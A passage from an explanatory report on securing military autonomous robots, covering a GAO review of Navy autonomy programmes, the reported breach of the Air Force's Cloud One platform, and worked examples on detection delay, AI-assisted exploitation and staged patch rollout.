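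GAO was concerned mainly with money, leadership and the speed of development. Its public summary does not discuss security in service, so it is only indirect evidence about who installs patches or cancels keys. But a navy that has not settled who develops its robots is probably also unclear about who maintains their security. Dividing the work among separate organisations could also leave shared flaws unrepaired. If a robot boat and a robot submarine use the same computer, the boat's office might repair a flaw without telling the submarine's office.

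GAO also suggested that Congress change a law that restricts who can lead the Navy's purchasing of autonomous systems, so that the person responsible has enough authority. The same applies in a small unit, where if a maintainer is responsible for patches but lacks the authority to take a robot off duty to install one, the robot will stay unpatched whenever the officer in charge is busy.

### The Cloud One breach

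Cloud One is the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform. It began in 2017 and runs on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Its applications handle pay, personnel records, logistics and maintenance. One application tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations, and another combines air-defence radar data from across North America.

On 27 November 2026 Reuters reported, citing five anonymous sources, that hackers had breached the US Air Force's Cloud One platform (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two of the sources said that staff had discovered the intrusion in the month or so before the report, while upgrading the system. One said that the intruders had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, which the source compared to a universal remote control. In theory, the intruders could have checked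 which aircraft were fit to fly or where spare parts were going, but it is unclear whether they did. None of the reports describes an attack on a weapon.

The discovery also led the Air Force to pause the transfer of more applications to Cloud One, and some users lost their administrator rights. Staff could not update applications already running there, just as the technology industry was disclosing a new batch of serious flaws. An intrusion can therefore delay the repair of unrelated flaws.

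#### How reassuring is the official account?

The Associated Press gave a milder account the next day, carried in JC Post's *New details on the hack of the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). An anonymous person familiar with the incident said the hackers had got in early in 2026 but described the breach as a minor nuisance that had not affected any mission-critical or classified systems. The person also said Stanton's command had dealt with the threat. Two White House councils were still investigating.

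Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told DefenseScoop (*Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach*, 2026) that an adversary could make good use of personnel and logistics data. She also asked how well the Pentagon protects its classified systems if hackers can reach less important data so easily. Her point about the data is stronger, because a list of spare parts can reveal which aircraft are grounded. A breach of an unclassified system is weaker evidence about the security of classified ones, which usually have separate networks and stricter controls.

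Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's chief software officer until 2021, thought the service should detect such intrusions "in minutes, let alone days". He has a stake in the argument because he has accused the Air Force of neglecting the continuous monitoring he wanted for Cloud One, but the long delay in detection supports his view. If the hackers entered early in the year and staff found them in the autumn, the hackers probably had access for at least six months.

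In 2023, Cloud One's leaders claimed a "100% success rate" against attempts to break in, but that figure can include only the attempts that somebody noticed.

#### A change of contractor

The technology company Leidos took over from SAIC as the main contractor in May 2026, according to DefenseScoop. Reuters dates the change to 2025, perhaps because Leidos won the work that December (Washington Technology, *Leidos wins $455M Air Force cloud architecture job*, 2025). If the anonymous account is right that the intruders got in early in the year, they were probably already inside when Leidos took over. A new contractor may not know which accounts and connections are normal, so a handover is a good time to check all of them. There is no public evidence that either company was at fault.

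Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got, whether they took any data or which flaw they used. Chaillan and Rajic thought the hackers had probably not needed AI. The Air Force says it does not comment on the security of specific systems, so outsiders cannot check the claim that the damage was minor.

### An hour or six months

The longer an intruder goes undetected, the more machines they can reach. Suppose an intruder takes over the laptop that the hypothetical unit's maintainers plug into their robots, and can change any setting the laptop is allowed to change. The maintainers visit one robot each working day, so they reach all 20 in a month. The table counts a robot as exposed from the day after its first visit.

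| Time until the unit finds the intruder | Robots connected to the laptop | Total exposure in robot working days |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| One week | 5 | 10 |
| One month | 20 | 190 |
| Six months | 20 | 2,190 |

If the unit finds the intruder after an hour, it can disconnect the laptop and has at most one robot to inspect. After six months, it has to inspect all 20 and work out which of their past actions it can still trust. The number of robots to inspect stops growing after a month, but the longer the intruder goes unnoticed, the more past actions the unit has to check.

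Late detection also makes repair harder. If the unit keeps logs and backups for 90 days but discovers an intrusion after six months, it has no record of how the intruder got in and no backup from before the intrusion. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that "you can't really recover if you don't even know that you've been attacked".

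Because the laptop has to be connected by cable, the unit has time to notice an intruder. If the laptop could change all 20 robots at once over a network, the intruder might need only a minute, and quick detection would help much less.

Maintenance can reveal an intrusion, as the Cloud One upgrade did. A unit that delays upgrades leaves old flaws in its systems and loses a chance to detect an intruder who has already exploited them.

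### AI in the race between attack and repair

Stanton said in September that the number of zero-day flaws, for which no patch exists when attackers learn of them, had risen tenfold. He also warned that AI lets attackers combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws and could leave the minor ones for later.

A backlog of minor flaws is more dangerous than its length suggests, because an attacker can combine them. There are 720 ways to choose three flaws in order from a list of ten (10 × 9 × 8), but 59,280 from a list of 40, about 82 times as many. Nearly all of these combinations are useless to an attacker, but an AI agent can check them much faster than a person can.

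AI also helps defenders. A supplier can use AI agents to search its own source code for flaws to repair before anyone outside sees the product. The US Army's cyber command has set up a task force to build agents for the Pentagon's network.

Once defenders find a flaw, someone still has to write, test and approve a patch, then install it on every robot. AI cannot speed up all of these steps equally. An enemy can also find the flaw by comparing a published patch with the old software.

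Suppose an enemy once needed 30 working days to turn that knowledge into an attack. The hypothetical unit, patching one robot a day by cable, would have patched all 20 robots ten days before the attack was ready. If an AI agent cut the enemy's time to one day, 19 robots would be unpatched when the attack was ready. Even if AI helped the supplier write the patch in an hour, the maintainers would need 20 working days to install it on every robot.

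The unit could patch its fleet faster by sending urgent patches over the radio, but a malicious update could then reach the whole fleet just as quickly. One compromise is to accept urgent patches by radio only if both the supplier and an independent tester have signed them, and to install everything else by cable.

### When a patch disables the weapon

A patch can also cause the same kind of harm as an attack. The Associated Press reported that officials had identified patches to the Federal Aviation Administration's communications network as a likely reason aircraft were grounded across the United States in November 2026. The patches were a response to problems that AI had found. A faulty patch on an air-defence robot could leave a base unprotected.

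Stanton wants faster maintenance, but he also said he could not accept the risk that an AI agent's change to a network's settings might cut off an infantryman's radio during a fight. He suggested testing changes on digital twins, which are software copies of a system. These tests can reveal many faults, but only those that depend on features included in the copy.

Suppose an untested patch has a 2 per cent chance of disabling every robot that receives it, and ten days of testing reduces this to 0.5 per cent. In the meantime, each day brings a small chance that an enemy uses the flaw to disable every unpatched robot. The unit could instead patch two robots first, watch them for a day and then patch the other 18. If a faulty patch always shows itself within that day, the average losses are roughly these:

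| Method | Robots lost if the daily chance of attack is 0.1% | Robots lost if it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patch all 20 at once | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Test for ten days, then patch all 20 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Patch two, then the other 18 a day later | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Testing a patch for ten days is better than patching everything immediately only when the daily chance of attack is below 0.15 per cent. AI raises that chance, so long delays are becoming harder to justify. Patching two robots first is the best method in both columns, because it limits the damage from a bad patch and leaves the other robots exposed for only one extra day.

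This result depends on the fault appearing quickly. If a patch makes robots fail only in extreme cold, or only when they fire, a day in the workshop will not reveal it. The unit should therefore have the two trial robots do as much of their normal work as possible, including firing on a range.

The unit also needs a way to restore working software after a bad patch. Because its robots reject old version numbers, the supplier should sign a renumbered copy of the old software before releasing the patch. The copy would bring back the old flaw, so the unit should install it only if the patch fails.

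A commander in the middle of a battle may reasonably postpone even a careful update, but she should set a date for it when she does, because a series of reasonable postponements can leave a robot unpatched for years.
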